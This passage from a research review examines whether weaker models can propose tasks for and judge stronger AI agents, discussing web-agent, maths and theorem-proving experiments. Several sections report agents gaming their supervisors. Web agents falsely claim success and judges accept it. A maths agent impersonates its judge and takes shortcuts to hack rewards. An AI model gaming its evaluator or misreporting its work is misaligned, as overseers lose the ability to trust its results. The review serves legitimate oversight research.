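The update in the 2025 conference version starts from REINFORCE, a standard RL method that multiplies the log-probability of an attempt's actions by the attempt's total reward. Since that total is always 1 or 0, REINFORCE reduces to filtered behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to imitate only the attempts that received a 1. The agent made 4,096 attempts per round on the live websites.

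### Replacing the supervisor

Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on three sets of tasks. WebVoyager has 557 tasks on 13 live websites, such as Amazon and GitHub. WebArena Easy has 208 tasks on self-hosted copies of a map, a forum and a shop. The researchers rewrote the forum and shop tasks to be easier, because the agent's real success rate on the originals was below 2%. The third set has 500 tasks that Claude wrote for 85 websites where the agent had not practised.

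They then used Qwen2VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, instead of Claude 3 Sonnet as the proposer and evaluator. The smaller Qwen2VL model, with 7 billion parameters, was a very poor web agent.

| | WebArena Easy | WebVoyager | Websites without practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2VL-7B acting as the agent | 7.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| LLaVa-7B before practice | 18.0% | 14.9% | 9.1% |
| LLaVa-7B, supervised by Qwen2VL-7B | 23.1% | 21.7% | 13.7% |
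| LLaVa-7B, supervised by Qwen2VL-72B | 26.0% | 23.6% | 15.9% |
| LLaVa-7B, supervised by Claude 3 Sonnet | 24.6% | 22.3% | 16.3% |
| Share of the Claude-supervised gain that Qwen2VL-7B achieved | 77% | 92% | 64% |

The supervisors differed far more in ability than the agents they trained. On WebArena Easy, Claude 3 Sonnet itself completed 36.0% of tasks, nearly five times as many as Qwen2VL-7B, but their agents' scores differed by only 1.5 points. On the map site, Qwen2VL-7B itself completed only 0.7% of tasks, but the agent it supervised rose from 15.2% to 20.2%, slightly higher than the agent Claude supervised. The choice of supervisor mattered much more on the shop site, where the agent rose from 25.4% to 42.3% under Claude but only to 28.6% under Qwen2VL-7B.

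These numbers are noisy. On WebArena Easy, the gain is 5.1 points, with a standard error of about 4 points if we treat the scores before and after practice as independent. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both scores come from the same tasks, and the gain on WebVoyager is clearer. But the differences between supervisors are so small that the shares in the last row are only rough estimates. The averages are also uncertain. Weighting the published scores for the three WebArena sites by their number of tasks gives 25.4% under Claude, not 24.6%, which would lower the 77% to 73%.

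The WebVoyager comparison may be uneven too. On Google Search, the agent supervised by Qwen2VL-7B scored 3.0%, which matches 1 success in 33 tasks, while the starting agent scored 9.3%, which matches 4 in 43. The two agents may therefore not have been tested on the same tasks.

A larger, 34-billion-parameter agent also improved with practice, from 22.2% to 33.0% on WebVoyager. Only Claude supervised it, so the evidence for weak supervision comes entirely from the 7-billion-parameter agent.

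### Was the gain imitation?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gains come from an asymmetry between the models' abilities "instead of naively imitating a stronger VLM" (vision-language model). This is largely right for the practice stage, because the agent trained only on its own thoughts and actions, while Qwen2VL-7B contributed tasks and yes/no verdicts. Qwen2VL-7B also had little web skill for the agent to copy, as it completed 1.4% of WebVoyager tasks.

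However, most of the agent's final score on WebArena Easy came from imitation. Copying Claude raised the score from 0% to 18.0%, and practice under Qwen2VL-7B added 5.1 points.

The demonstrations also make elicitation a serious alternative explanation for the gain. About three quarters of them were failures, so the agent learned to imitate Claude's failures as well as its successes. Filtering the agent's attempts could then have brought out successful behaviour it had already copied. Dropping the failed demonstrations before training might have achieved some of the same gain more simply, but the published comparisons don't include an agent trained only on the successful ones.

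A study of the agent's errors fits this explanation. Before practice, the agent gave answers that the screen did not support in 37% of cases. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the agent imitating the look of the demonstrations without checking that its answers were correct. After practice under Claude, the rate fell to 23%. An agent could learn to stop making up answers without learning much about using websites. But the 34-billion-parameter agent's error rate on basic actions, such as choosing the right button, also fell from 45% to 21%. That looks more like improved skill, though it could also be existing skill used more consistently.

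The results on new websites are weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem. The agent did not practise on these 85 websites, but Claude's demonstrations came from the same 85, so they were not new to the agent.

Agents can also solve many WebVoyager tasks by searching Google instead of navigating the given website. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a simple agent that searches Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. PAE's agent could go to Google at any step, and one of the two examples Zhou and colleagues give of a newly learned skill is turning to Google when a website has no direct link. Learning to do this more often would raise the agent's WebVoyager score considerably without making it much better at navigating websites.

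### Was the supervisor really weaker?

Qwen2VL-7B was the weaker web agent only after LLaVa-7B had learned from Claude. Before that, LLaVa-7B scored 0.0% on WebArena Easy and Qwen2VL-7B scored 7.5%. Qwen2VL-7B may well be better at reading images too, which is most of an evaluator's job. Its failures as an agent also suggest this, since Zhou and colleagues found that it mostly lacked basic navigation skills, and a model can understand a page but still pick the wrong numbered box to click.

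Zhou and colleagues compare the two models only as web agents. Testing how well each reads screenshots would show whether the supervisor, Qwen2VL-7B, was weaker at the job it was doing. If it reads them better, the experiment still shows that a poor web agent can be a useful supervisor. But it would not show that a model can supervise one with stronger perception, which is closer to people overseeing systems more capable than themselves.

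The accuracy of Qwen2VL-7B's verdicts is also unknown. For Claude, people checked 200 attempts by each of several agents on WebVoyager. By their judgment, Claude correctly accepted 20.6% of attempts, correctly rejected 70.8%, wrongly accepted 4.2% and wrongly rejected 4.4%. It therefore accepted 82% of successes and 5.6% of failures, so keeping only the attempts it accepted multiplies the odds of success by about 15. The preprint describes open models as unreliable evaluators, which seems to conflict with its own results, and the conference version omits that sentence.

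Claude also scored the WebVoyager tests, so an agent that had learned to exploit Claude's mistakes during practice would have kept that advantage in the test. The agent that practised under Qwen2VL-7B had no chance to learn this, so the bias would make the weak supervisor look worse than it was. The bias is probably small, because Claude's estimates of each agent's overall success rate differed from people's by only 1.7 points on average. WebArena Easy avoids this bias because programs check the results, so it is the better evidence for the main claim even though it has fewer tasks.

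### Separating the tasks from the verdicts

Because Zhou and colleagues replaced the proposer and evaluator together, their results can't show which role mattered. Qwen2VL-7B's tasks might have suited the agent better than Claude's and made up for worse verdicts, or the reverse. Separating the roles takes two more training runs:

| | Claude's verdicts | Qwen2VL-7B's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's tasks | 24.6% | not run |
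| Qwen2VL-7B's tasks | not run | 23.1% |

Both agents in a column would score the same if performance depended only on the verdicts, and both agents in a row would if it depended only on the tasks. With 208 test tasks, a 1.5-point difference is too small to show which matters. Finding out reliably would take several thousand test tasks for each agent, or a harder setting in which the supervisors' results differ more.

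A better version of the experiment would add a run with uninformative verdicts, to measure how much the agent gains from practice alone. It would also start from an agent that had copied only successful demonstrations, and measure each evaluator's error rates on the same human-labelled attempts. The researchers could then check whether the agent gains more when the verdicts are more accurate, as it should if the evaluator's judgement causes the gain. Experiments on proposers alone and experiments with random rewards have since tested parts of this design in other domains.

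### Judging steps instead of outcomes

In one comparison, PAE keeps Claude 3 Sonnet as the supervisor but has it judge each step instead of the result. Zhou and colleagues asked Claude whether each step brought the agent closer to its goal, and trained the agent on every step that Claude approved. The agent ended up worse than before practice. Claude approved too many bad steps, probably because judging a step is harder than judging a result. A click's usefulness may depend on what comes several pages later.

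Claude also wrote a small program to check each task, for instance by comparing the final web address with the right one. Claude often invented addresses that did not exist, so no attempt could pass and the agent could learn nothing from most tasks. Checking tasks with these programs also worked less well than judging the outcome from screenshots.

The step-by-step result is some of the best evidence in PAE that verdicts matter. Claude was far better at web tasks than Qwen2VL-7B, but training on Claude's step verdicts made the agent worse, while training on Qwen2VL-7B's outcome verdicts made it better. If the agent had only needed to practise on its own output to bring out its abilities, both runs should have helped. But the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the step-by-step run also trained the agent on parts of failed attempts.

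Step verdicts can help when true outcomes keep them in check. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, trained an agent to use a desktop computer with rewards that combined both. If $O$ is the attempt's true outcome, +1 or −1, and $\bar{S}_i$ is the average of several model verdicts on step $i$, each also +1 or −1, the reward for that step is

$$R_i = O + \bar{S}_i.$$

Steps in successful attempts score between 0 and 2, and steps in failed attempts score between −2 and 0, so a step from a failed attempt can never outscore one from a successful attempt, however generous the step verdicts are. PAE's step-by-step run had no such safeguard.

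The desktop agent's success rate rose from 40.4% to 48.3% with a fixed judge, the same 8-billion-parameter model that the agent started from. This judge assessed 86.0% of individual steps correctly, but its step verdicts predicted the outcome of an attempt with only 55.2% accuracy. After the judge was also trained, partly on true outcomes, these accuracies rose to 91.3% and 60.4%. Wang and colleagues report that an agent can learn better from the step verdicts of a judge trained this way than from outcome labels, but in this method the judge needed ground truth to give good verdicts.

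### How accurately models judge web agents

Later tests support the asymmetry behind PAE, at least for short tasks with a visible result. The most useful, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), compared 12 model judges with expert labels on 1,302 attempts by four models at five sets of web tasks. It mainly measured *precision*, the share of accepted attempts that were real successes.

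Four models served as both agents and judges, so their abilities in the two roles can be compared directly on the WebArena tasks. As judges, they read a text description of the final page.

| Model | Completes the task, according to experts | Precision as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 68.2% |

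Llama 3.3 completed less than half as many tasks as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but was almost as precise a judge. This is better evidence of the asymmetry between completing tasks and judging them than PAE's training results, because it doesn't depend on what an agent learned from demonstrations. However, the evidence is limited to four large models, and precision doesn't measure how many successes a judge misses.

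No judge exceeded 70% precision over all five sets of tasks. Lù and colleagues conclude that this severely limits the judges' usefulness for training, since about 30% of the attempts an agent learned from would be failures. That seems too pessimistic, because selection would still help at first. On WebArena, only about 38% of all attempts were successes, compared with 70% of those GPT-4o accepted. GPT-4o's selection therefore multiplied the odds of success by nearly four, twice as much as the judge in the earlier worked example.

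The types of error are more worrying, because judges tended to believe what the agent wrote. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row and wrote that it had found the right product, and the judge accepted this. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In a third case, the agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge counted it as bought. Training on such verdicts would make these false claims more common, like the persuasive wrong answers in the earlier worked example.

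Checks written as programs have the opposite problem of rejecting real successes. An agent asked for the national park nearest to Maine's largest city named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the program rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. Such programs recognised only 55.9% of the attempts that experts judged successful, though 83.8% of the attempts they accepted were real successes. PAE's scores on WebArena Easy may have a similar problem, since an agent can gain points there by learning to answer in the expected form.

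### Better judges and longer attempts

A judge can avoid some of these errors by ignoring the agent's own account. Xue and colleagues developed WebJudge, a method that lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and gives a verdict based on those screenshots and the list of actions. It doesn't read the agent's thoughts or final answer. On the attempts that Lù and colleagues had collected, GPT-4o's precision rose from 69.8% to 73.7% with this method. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini reached 82.0%, but it rejected many successful attempts.

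On 300 tasks across 136 websites, WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts. *StructAgent* (2026) used an open model with 27 billion parameters in a similar way, and it agreed with people on 129 of 150 attempts. It wrongly accepted 7 and wrongly rejected 14. Wrong rejections do less harm in training, because they only waste good attempts. Agreement can't go much higher, because two experts labelling the same WebArena attempts agreed only 89.3% of the time.

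PAE's evaluator looks at the last three screenshots of an attempt, so it may not work on longer tasks, where an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong dates, may no longer be visible at the end. PAE's agents had at most ten steps, so three screenshots covered a good part of each attempt. Operator, a web agent that OpenAI released in 2025, often produced more than 100. When Xue and colleagues tested a judge that saw only the final screenshot, it agreed with people on 84.7% of attempts by an older, simpler agent but only 71.7% of Operator's.

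Even a complete set of screenshots sometimes doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. If the task is to take two photos on a phone, for example, the camera app may not show whether it saved them. In *ProRe*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore let the evaluator use the phone after the agent had finished, for instance to look in the photo gallery. Across three agents, its verdicts were 93.7% accurate, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the record of the attempt.

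Looking something up was still easier than doing the task. On one set of phone tasks, the same model completed 66.7% of the checks and 53.6% of the tasks. On another, it completed 65.9% of the checks and 27.5% of the tasks, and the checks took about half as many steps. But an evaluator that has to operate the phone needs some of the agent's skills. When Dai and colleagues tried different models as the evaluator, a model that completed 59.5% of tasks as an agent judged with 93.1% accuracy, and one that completed 35.7% judged with 86.2% accuracy. The gap in accuracy was much smaller than the gap in task completion, but judging ability was no longer independent of acting ability.

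One phone agent in the same study completed only 7.9% of its tasks, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have been about 92% accurate. Two of the judges that only read the record were 93.0% accurate on this agent's attempts, but their other scores imply that they recognised one of its nine successes and accepted none of its failures. Filtered behaviour cloning could still use such a judge, since everything it accepts is correct, but the agent would need many attempts to learn much.

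Better agents also make mistakes that are harder to see. In early 2025, Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks that Xue and colleagues set, while most other agents completed about 30%. Of Operator's failures, 58% came from filtering or sorting errors, such as setting the wrong price range. A made-up answer is easy to reject when no screenshot supports it, but the results of a slightly wrong search look almost the same as the correct results.

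## Experiments on task proposers that cannot solve the target problems

In the web experiments, the weak model both wrote the tasks and judged the attempts, so the results don't show how useful it was as a proposer alone. Maths and programming are better suited to studying proposers, because attempts can be checked against a known answer or by a program instead of by the model.

Setting a problem can be far easier than solving it. For example, a computer can easily multiply two primes of several hundred digits each, but no ordinary computer can recover those primes from the product in a reasonable time. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) use this asymmetry for programming tasks. Their proposer first writes a program, then a problem that the program solves. Running the program gives the correct outputs, so the proposer never has to solve a problem it has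 set.

But a problem with a known answer is worth practising on only if the question makes sense, the agent solves it some of the time, and the practice helps with the target problems. The proposer also has to keep coming up with different tasks. None of this obviously requires the proposer to solve the target problems.

### Why half-solved tasks teach the most

If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, its scores of 1 and 0 have variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. The same expression describes how much the agent can gain from a small update. If $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of success, then

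$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p),$$

so a small fixed shift in the log-odds raises the success rate most when the agent succeeds half the time. GRPO also needs groups that contain both successes and failures:

| Success rate | $p(1-p)$ | Groups of eight with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 8% |

GRPO partly compensates by standardising the scores. At a success rate of $p$, the average size of its weights is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 1.0 at 50%, 0.6 at 10% and 0.2 at 1%.

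Many methods therefore reward the proposer for difficulty. Yoshiyama and colleagues use the reward $1 - 2|s - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, where $s$ is the share of the agent's attempts that succeed. This reward is highest when half the attempts succeed. Absolute Zero, an earlier system in which a model sets its own programming tasks, popularised a different reward, which is $1-s$ if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. This favours much harder tasks. With 32 attempts per task, the expected reward is highest for tasks the agent solves about 11% of the time.

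*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has no correct answers from which to compute $s$, so it uses the share of attempts that agree on the most common answer. A question with a missing number could therefore earn the full reward if the agent is split between two guesses. *Agent0* also rewards tasks that lead the agent to run code, and penalises near-repeats. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.2% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for the untrained model with the same code tool. Agreement can evidently measure difficulty well enough to produce some improvement.

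None of these rewards measures whether a task is relevant to the target problems. An agent might solve exactly half of a set of crossword clues, but practising on them would not improve its calculus.

### Rewarding the proposer for the agent's progress

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, rewarded the proposer directly for how much its tasks helped. Their method, SOAR, uses two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as teacher and student. The target problems were competition maths problems that this model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The researchers kept half of them for testing. The teacher never sees the target problems. Its prompt lists topics such as algebra and geometry and asks for an original question with an answer.

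In each round, the teacher writes four sets of 64 questions. Four copies of the student train on each set for 10 steps, with the teacher's answers as the key, and then attempt 64 of the hard training problems. The teacher's reward for a set $X$ is the average improvement on those problems:

$$R(X) = \text{accuracy after training on } X - \text{accuracy before}.$$

The student normally returns to its earlier state after each round. But if recent rewards average more than one percentage point, SOAR saves the best question set and uses a student trained on it as the new starting point. The saved collections contained 128 to 256 questions.

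To test the saved questions, Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh students on them together with the hard training problems and their true answers. They then measured pass@32 on the hard problems kept for testing, which came from two collections, MATH and HARP:

| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems only, with four times as many attempts | 12.4% | not run |
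| Hard problems and questions from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Hard problems and SOAR's saved questions | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Hard problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Hard problems and all 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0% | 16.2% |

SOAR's questions gave about 75% as much improvement on MATH as the full MATH training set did, and about half as much on HARP. They also helped on a third collection, OlympiadBench, where pass@32 was 6.9% after training on hard problems alone, 10.6% with the questions developed for MATH, and 12.0% with those developed for HARP. But students still failed almost every individual attempt; on MATH, pass@1 rose from 0.5% to 1.7%.

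SOAR's advantage over the difficulty reward is less certain than it looks from the averages. On MATH, the standard deviation between runs was 5.3 points for SOAR's questions and 7.5 for questions from the difficulty-rewarded teachers. Only three teachers were trained with the difficulty reward, and one wrote questions that led to little or no progress. Questions from an untrained teacher also sometimes worked as well as SOAR's, so training the teacher mainly made good results more reliable.

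The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard MATH problems, which is the best evidence that setting useful problems and solving hard ones are separate abilities. "Cannot solve" is a slight exaggeration, because the original model had failed each of the MATH test problems 128 times but solved 7.5% of them at least once in 32 new attempts. Sundaram and colleagues report pass@k only up to 32, so with several hundred attempts the original model might also solve many of the problems that the student newly solved.

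SOAR doesn't show that a weaker model can teach a stronger one, because its teacher and student start out identical. It also uses the true answers to the hard problems. The teacher never sees these problems, but their answers determine which of its questions earn a reward, and the student later trains on those answers too. Nobody could compute this reward for problems whose answers are unknown.

In an experiment by Yoshiyama and colleagues, the proposer sees the target programming problem, but training uses no information about whether solutions to that problem are correct. With no verifier to filter the final submissions, the method raised the share that were correct by 35 percentage points on problems that the original 8-billion-parameter model solved less than 70% of the time. On problems it solved at most 10% of the time, the gain was close to zero. This doesn't contradict SOAR, since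 a rise from 0.5% to 1.7% would be hard to see with only eight scored submissions per problem. But it suggests that self-written tasks are much less useful when successes are rare and no true answers guide the proposer.

SOAR is also expensive. One run with a 3-billion-parameter model took 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates progress without training copies of the student. It calculates the direction in which learning a task's solution would move the agent's weights, $g_{\text{task}}$, and the direction in which learning the solutions to some reference problems would move them, $g_{\text{ref}}$. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

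$$r = \frac{\langle g_{\text{task}}, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

The reward is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. A 7-billion-parameter model practised on its own programming tasks, with 32 maths problems and their known solutions as the reference. It averaged 50.4% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 47.7% under Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. A single run that gave the proposer no reward reached 48.0%, so rewarding difficulty did not help with maths. The results for three runs varied by a few points, so the maths gain is uncertain. The programming score went from 56.9% to 58.4%, a smaller but more consistent gain. The 200-step runs took 95 GPU-hours on average, while 20 steps of a reimplementation of SOAR took 109.

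### Whether the answers have to be right

Sundaram and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to check the teachers' questions and answers. They also measured the questions' variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct concepts a set contains.

| Source of questions | Well-posed | Answer correct | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Teacher rewarded for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
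| Teacher rewarded for progress | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0 to 34.7 |
| SOAR's saved questions | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

SOAR's saved questions were more useful than those from the difficulty-rewarded teachers, although only a third of SOAR's questions had correct answers and most of the other teachers' questions did. One SOAR question was to find $x$ from a single equation with two unknowns, and the answer provided was 3. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that well-posed questions matter more than correct answers.

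The table supports only part of this claim. It shows that a proposer can be useful even if most of its answers are wrong. But SOAR's saved questions were well-posed about as often as those from the difficulty-rewarded teachers, so well-posedness can't explain why SOAR's questions worked better. Variety is a more likely reason, as Sundaram and colleagues also suggest. Compared with the untrained teacher, rewarding progress also increased the share of correct answers by nearly as much as the share of well-posed questions. Training again on the same questions with corrected answers would directly test whether correctness matters.

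A wrong answer in the answer key may do little harm because the student rarely gives the same wrong answer. If none of the student's attempts match the key, it learns almost nothing from that question. The student also received a small reward for putting any final answer in the required format. That reward can't explain all of SOAR's advantage, because the students trained only on hard problems received it too.

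### How self-written tasks go wrong

SOAR's students trained on a small, fixed set of questions alongside real problems. But when a model continually writes its own training tasks, badly posed ones can ruin it. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short Python programs and predict their output. A filter ran each program twice and discarded it if it crashed or gave two different outputs. Accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% with the filter, but fell below 1% without it, even when the rewards came from running the programs. Without the filter, training had filled with programs that had no right answer to learn because their output depended on things like random ordering.

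The filter mattered even more when the reward was agreement among the agent's 16 attempts. The agent then learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, and ambiguous programs earned higher rewards than clear ones. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language where every program has one definite output. There, training without the filter no longer collapsed with ground-truth rewards, but it still did with agreement rewards. In Python, letting through 5% of the programs that failed the check widened the gap between agreement and accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44.

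This is encouraging for weak proposers in programming, because running a program twice takes no skill. There is no equally simple check for whether a maths question makes sense or whether a task can be done on a given website.

Checking answers perfectly doesn't guarantee useful tasks either. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. For each unsolved target theorem, a proposer wrote an easier, related one. When the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, over 80% of its theorems were eventually long statements joining many alternatives with "or", compared with less than 10% of the real ones. The model could prove more of the proposer's theorems, but this didn't help it prove more of the targets.

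Bailey and colleagues prevented this with a guide, a frozen copy of the original model that scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score. According to curves fitted to the results, the agent would eventually solve 67.1% of the target theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. This difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1% variation in the fitted limit when the researchers dropped data at random. Still, the guide stayed fixed while the agent became a much better prover, so this is some evidence that a weaker model can recognise useful tasks for a stronger one. The researchers supplied part of the judgement by reading bad theorems and revising the guide's instructions.

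Freezing the proposer also prevents it from learning to exploit its reward, but the agent then runs out of tasks that are hard enough. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, a frozen proposer was better than none but worse than a trained one, even when the trained one had no guide. *Search Self-play* (2025) reports a similar result for agents that search for information. With a fixed proposer, the agent's reward quickly levelled off near 0.9 and the agent began to overfit. The fixed proposers in the web experiments might also have limited the agents in longer runs.

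A proposer can also exploit a progress reward if it sees the problem that defines progress. *CompassPlay* also trained a theorem prover, showing the proposer a solved theorem and using that theorem's proof as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to copy the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed, compared with less than 1% under a difficulty reward. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. The prover then needed 40% less computation to solve as many theorems as it had under the difficulty reward, though each method had only one run.

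*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) identifies another source of instability: the right difficulty changes as the agent learns. Suppose the agent solves half the tasks at difficulty 5, and the proposer is writing tasks at 5.5. The reward pushes the proposer towards easier tasks. But if the agent's level meanwhile rises to 6, tasks at 5.5 are already too easy, and the update makes them even easier. When Fan and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that trains proposer and agent in turn, the tasks became harder in the third round, easier in the fourth and harder again in the fifth.

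DARC avoids this by training the proposer first, using a fixed model to measure difficulty. The proposer receives a document and a target success rate, such as 80%, 50% or 20%, and its reward depends on how close the fixed model's success rate on its question is to the target. It is penalized for questions unrelated to the document. The agent then trains on the finished questions, from easy to hard. To produce the answers for this training, a copy of the agent that can read the document attempts each question several times, and a majority vote decides the answer.

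### A smaller proposer

A limited literature search found no experiment that made the proposer smaller than the agent while holding a ground-truth reward fixed. In one setup, *Learning What to Practice* (2026) pairs an 8-billion-parameter agent with a 4-billion-parameter model whose diagnoses of failures guide new questions. However, the training doesn't use true answers, and the smaller model may not be the weaker one, because it has had instruction training and the agent has not.

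In the closest match, a test in *DARC*, Fan and colleagues used questions written by a 4-billion-parameter proposer to train an 8-billion-parameter agent from the same model family. Before any of this training, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.1% on five maths benchmarks and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.3%.

| 8-billion-parameter agent | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
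| Before training | 63.3% | 33.1% |
| Trained on the smaller proposer's questions | 70.9% | 37.5% |
| Trained on questions from a proposer its own size | 71.1% | 37.8% |

The smaller proposer's questions gave 97% of the improvement in maths and 94% of the improvement in general reasoning. This is good evidence that a proposer can be weaker than the agent without much loss. But the rewards were based on majority votes rather than true answers, and Fan and colleagues don't explicitly say which model's answers were counted in this comparison. If they were the smaller model's, the experiment changed the answers used for rewards as well as the questions.

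The small difference between proposers could also mean that the choice of questions hardly matters in this setting. When Fan and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter agent on questions from a model that had not learned to control difficulty, its maths score rose from 53.1% to 65.5%, compared with 66.7% with the trained proposer. Using only easy questions gave 65.3%, and next-word training on the source documents gave 62.9%. These agents had no instruction training beforehand, so much of the improvement may have come from drawing out abilities they already had, which almost any sensible set of questions could do.

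## Experiments that reward a stronger model with a weaker judge

A judge's mistakes are more dangerous than errors in a proposer's answer key. An error in the key often does little harm because the agent rarely gives that wrong answer. But any wrong answer a judge accepts is one the agent gave, and training makes the agent give it more often. Several experiments have measured how much an agent gains from a fallible judge before these mistakes dominate training. The results range from a useful improvement to an almost complete loss of accuracy.

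### Reward models and overoptimisation

The first careful measurements used *reward models*, which learn from pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer, and which return a score instead of a written verdict. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how the true score changes when an agent trains on a reward model's score. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons and then supplied the agent's rewards.

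The agent's true score rose at first and then fell, which Gao and colleagues call *overoptimisation*. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained agent and the original, a measure of how far the agent's output probabilities have moved. For RL, the true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the score rises, and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the score is $\beta d^*$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. If $\beta$ is 0.4 instead, it peaks at 1.79 when $d$ is 4.5. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so agents could train on them for longer before the true score began to fall.

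Some of these reward models were tiny compared with the agents. One with 12 million parameters supplied rewards to agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion. The larger agent gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller agent's, and the gap between predicted and true scores was similar. This suggests that a bigger agent is not necessarily better at exploiting a given reward model. But Gao and colleagues compared only two agent sizes, and they warn that the pattern may break down once agents are capable enough to manipulate the reward model actively. The tiny reward model also learned to judge entirely from labels produced by a model 500 times its size.

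Developers commonly penalise the agent for moving away from its original behaviour. In these experiments, the penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have. With either method, the developer has to know how much optimisation is too much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier research often takes the reward model as given and does not examine how much optimisation its preference data can support.

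### A weaker judge of competition maths

Kenton and colleagues used an ordinary language model as the judge instead of a trained reward model. Their agent was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that had been trained on demonstrations but not yet with RL. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. For each attempt, the judge read the problem and the agent's written solution, but not its private reasoning or the correct answer. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of "right" votes.

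Training on the judge's votes raised the agent's score from slightly below the judge's 66.7% to a peak of 72.6%. An agent trained on the correct answers scored 77.3%, so the PGR measured from the judge's score is 56%. The agent gained its last six points, approximately, after it had become better at the task than the judge.

After the peak, reward hacking lowered the agent's accuracy. By 30% of the way through training, the agent impersonated the judge in about 90% of its solutions, and by the 60% point it did so in almost all of them. It also took unjustified shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments became more superficial in response. They shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often repeated the agent's steps instead of checking them.

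Kenton and colleagues track the judge's decline with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. In the notation of the selection formula, with $q$ for the share of attempts the judge accepts,

$$\text{MCC} = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

The MCC is zero when the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and at that point selection no longer helps. With the judge alone, the MCC fell steadily during training. Because the MCC pools attempts at all problems, it can stay positive even while the judge misleads the agent on some of them.

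The hacking also carried over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, an agent with ground-truth rewards did much worse on held-out problems than on its training problems. The gap in reward was smaller for an agent rewarded by the judge. Their explanation is that a trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to fool it on others, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect how the agent behaves on many others.

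The experiment has no run with random verdicts, so it does not directly show whether the early gain came from the judge's verdicts or whether almost any reward would have improved the agent. In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the agent to give wrong answers, which greatly lowered its initial accuracy. Training on the judge's votes taught it to disregard the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at a level similar to the normal agent's. The agent could already solve these problems, so much of this improvement is elicitation. But random votes would have given it no reason to prefer right answers to the wrong ones it had been told to give, so the judge's verdicts must have carried useful information.

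### Adding a critic

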